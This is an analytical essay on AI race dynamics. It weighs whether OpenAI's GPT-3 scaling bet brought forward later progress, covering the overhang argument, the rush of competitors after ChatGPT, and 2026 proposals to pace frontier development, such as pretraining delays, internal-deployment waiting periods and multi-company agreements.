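The two extreme cases correspond to two simple pictures of AI progress. In a compute-limited world, the price of computing determines when advances happen, and clever ideas make little difference. In an insight-limited world, progress depends on somebody having a new idea or paying for an expensive test of an old one. The transformer and the scaling of GPT-2 up to GPT-3 were both such steps. If each step has to come before the next, a company that takes one early brings forward everything after it.

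GPT-3 itself better fits the insight-limited picture. Google and DeepMind had the chips but didn't use them this way, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* concluded in 2020 that the limiting factor was "less hardware than human". The essay quotes Ilya Sutskever making a similar point about the neural networks of the early 2010s. He said that the ideas already existed, and that once researchers had the data and compute, all they still needed was conviction.

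But the limit on progress can change over time. Once GPT-3 had convinced developers, those that wanted a better model mostly needed more chips and money. If they had been convinced two years later, they would have faced the same chip shortage later, but after two more years of falling hardware prices. This is another reason to think that some of the head start was lost over time.

### The overhang argument

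An overhang is computing power that is available and affordable but unused. Once a developer discovers what the hardware can do, it can improve its models very quickly, because it doesn't have to wait for chips. The roboticist Hans Moravec described something like this in 1998, when he argued that AI research had "marked time" for 30 of its first 50 years because the most powerful computers went to more prestigious work such as physics simulations.

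People who worry about sudden jumps can therefore see OpenAI's bet as helpful. If nobody had scaled up language models until, say, 2025, the first company to try might have gone from a model like GPT-2 to one far beyond GPT-3 within a year or two. By scaling early, OpenAI used up some of the overhang while the models were still fairly weak. This gave governments and the public more warning, and gave safety researchers real systems to study.

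The argument is strongest if compute is the limit, because then earlier models give warning of the most dangerous systems without making them arrive sooner. It is weaker if the early models also attract investment. *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million and that $10 million to $100 million would pay for models with trillions of parameters. So GPT-3 left most of the overhang in place and made it widely known. Investors then paid for far more chips than companies had been willing to buy before, which raised the spending limit that the argument assumes is fixed.

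The idea is still in use. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that developers test each new model for a minimum period before using it in their own work. The proposal would let them keep training during that period, partly because a halt would create "an algorithmic overhang", in which researchers would keep improving their methods and the next model would benefit from all the improvements at once.

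The reply to the overhang argument is that scaling early leaves less time to prepare for advanced AI. Both arguments can be right. If large language models get a head start of h and the carry-over is c, advanced AI arrives c × h sooner, which shortens the total time to prepare. But people also have (1 − c) × h more time to study language models before advanced AI arrives. With a two-year head start and a carry-over of 50%, advanced AI arrives a year sooner, but safety researchers have an extra year to work with real language models before it does.

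Whether that is a good trade depends on how useful safety research is before such models exist. Suppose a month of the earlier research is worth v months of research with the models. The bet removes h months of the first kind, worth v × h, and adds (1 − c) × h months of the second kind. It therefore helps only if:

v < 1 − c

For the bet to help, a month of early research has to be worth less than half a month of later research if carry-over is 50%, and about a quarter of a month or less if it is 73%. With full carry-over, the bet can't help.

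One argument for a low v is that much early writing on AI safety imagined a machine that pursued an explicit goal the way a computer program does. Language models learned from human writing and behaved quite differently, so some of that work may have been of no use. But some early research, such as Irving and Christiano's work on debate, clearly had some value. The overhang argument therefore justifies OpenAI's bet only if fairly little of the head start carried over, and the growth in spending after GPT-3 suggests that quite a lot did.

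### More competitors and less caution

A developer can also worsen a race by drawing in competitors or by making existing ones less careful. An earlier model doesn't necessarily do either. OpenAI drew in most of the extra competitors by publishing. If it had kept GPT-3 secret, Naver, AI21 Labs and Meta would have had nothing to copy.

Some of the rivalry was older than the bet and would have existed even if OpenAI had never scaled up a language model. In Mallaby's account of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into a single careful project. He was furious in 2015 when Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman, who had attended a DeepMind safety meeting and heard the lab's plans, backed OpenAI.

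In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Branwen thought it unlikely that other organizations would "kick off an 'arms race'" over GPT-3. Later in the essay, Branwen asked whether GPT-3 would start a race towards systems that then seemed absurdly ambitious, such as one a hundred times larger that also learned from video and robots. The answer given in an editor's note from October 2025 is "Roughly, yes."

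Gopher showed within months that the forecast was wrong about model building. The forecast stayed accurate for longer about products, because Google didn't release its chatbots to the general public until after ChatGPT came out. GPT-3 seems to have increased the number of competitors, who then seem to have become less cautious because of ChatGPT.

Mallaby writes that once consumers had taken to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime," and complained that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". Google's hurried release of Bard fits that description. OpenAI had felt the same pressure before there was any competing product, and rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar.

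It is harder to say how much of this the bet caused. Somebody would probably have released a popular chatbot about a year later, and Google might have panicked then instead. So OpenAI probably affected when companies became less careful more than whether they did. OpenAI also deserves only limited credit for alerting the public to the risks of AI, because another company's chatbot would have done that too.

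Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. His book includes the argument that competition between the United States and China made it almost impossible to restrain competition among American companies. This argument isn't convincing for the early years. Musk was reacting to DeepMind and Google when he helped found OpenAI, and Google rushed Bard out in response to ChatGPT, not to anything a Chinese company had done. Countries on worse terms than the United States and China are today have also signed treaties on nuclear weapons. Some competition was very likely, but its speed and the number of companies in it depended on decisions by a few people.

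### "If we don't build it, others will"

Developers often defend risky work by arguing that somebody else would do it anyway. Dario Amodei, who led the work on GPT-3 and now runs Anthropic, makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

If OpenAI hadn't built GPT-3, someone else almost certainly would have, though it would have taken about two years longer. A company that holds back can't prevent the technology, but it can give everyone else that extra time, and perhaps half of it or more at later milestones.

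The companies most likely to have built a model like GPT-3 instead were DeepMind, Google, and NVIDIA with Microsoft. None of them belonged to an authoritarian state. The nearest Chinese developers, Inspur and Baidu, were following GPT-3. OpenAI could have waited a year in 2019 with little risk of handing the lead to China, though it couldn't have been sure of that then.

A company also makes the claim truer by acting on it. By building GPT-3, OpenAI convinced doubters such as Hassabis and made others more likely to build the next model soon, whatever OpenAI did afterward.

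### A closer race in 2026

By late 2026 the leading developers were much closer together. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly tied at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Artificial Analysis' separate Intelligence Index ranks them first and second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

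The lead also changes hands quickly. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that an earlier OpenAI model was narrowly ahead of Anthropic's best on the Epoch index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that another Anthropic model had drawn level with it by 23 October. They also reported that the best model anyone can download scored about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. In 2020, OpenAI's nearest rival, DeepMind, was about 14 months behind.

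These rankings cover only released models, and a company could be hiding a better one, as DeepMind hid Gopher. But Amodei, who can see inside one company, also describes a close race. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he writes that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

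Amodei explained that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model from November to January because it wanted better security and alignment first. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and it is a large part of a lead of a few months, but it can still barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive worldwide. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the group's median estimate was that these capabilities would arrive only two to three days later as a result. That is a carry-over of 5% to 7% of the 42 days.

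The figure is so low mainly because Anthropic is postponing one training run, not its research. Its staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods with its existing AI models, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one that would have started in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

The group's model gives very different results for a rule that slows the research itself. Amodei has proposed a waiting period that would bar a company from using a new and much more capable model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate how long such a rule would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

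| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model postponed by 6 weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
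| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A waiting period can delay progress by more than its own length because it applies repeatedly. If AI systems do much of the research, a company that always has to use a slightly older system makes slower progress, so its next system comes later too. Gould and Bostock explain that the total delay is still only a few months because the older system is only slightly worse. All these figures depend on one forecasting model, and Lifland's are medians of very wide ranges.

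The six-week delay is therefore a poor guide to what would have happened if OpenAI had held back in 2019. Anthropic is withholding no information by waiting, since every competitor already knows from GPT-3 that larger models work better. Without OpenAI's bet, the researchers would also have worked on something else, so their methods for language models wouldn't have improved during the wait, which would have lasted about two years.

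Both parts of a head start, the observed lag and the example effect, are also much smaller now. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped work altogether today, the lag would be a few months at most, and the example effect would be close to zero because nobody needs convincing that scale works. One company's restraint would now delay progress much less than OpenAI's would have in 2019. An exception would be an expensive new idea that only one company believes in, as OpenAI believed in scale.

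Companies can also influence one another for the better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice are asked to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He has an obvious interest in believing that the benefit outweighs the harm.

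A close race makes acting alone less valuable but agreements more valuable. Suppose three companies are each three months apart. If only the leader stops, progress is delayed by three months. If all three stop, the delay lasts until a fourth company catches up or one of the three resumes. Each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little, although stopping together could achieve a lot. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies made a similar point in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. Sutskever, who had pushed for scale at OpenAI before almost anyone else, was among the supporters.

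Lifland doubts that even an agreement among American companies would be enough. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require a deal between the two countries.
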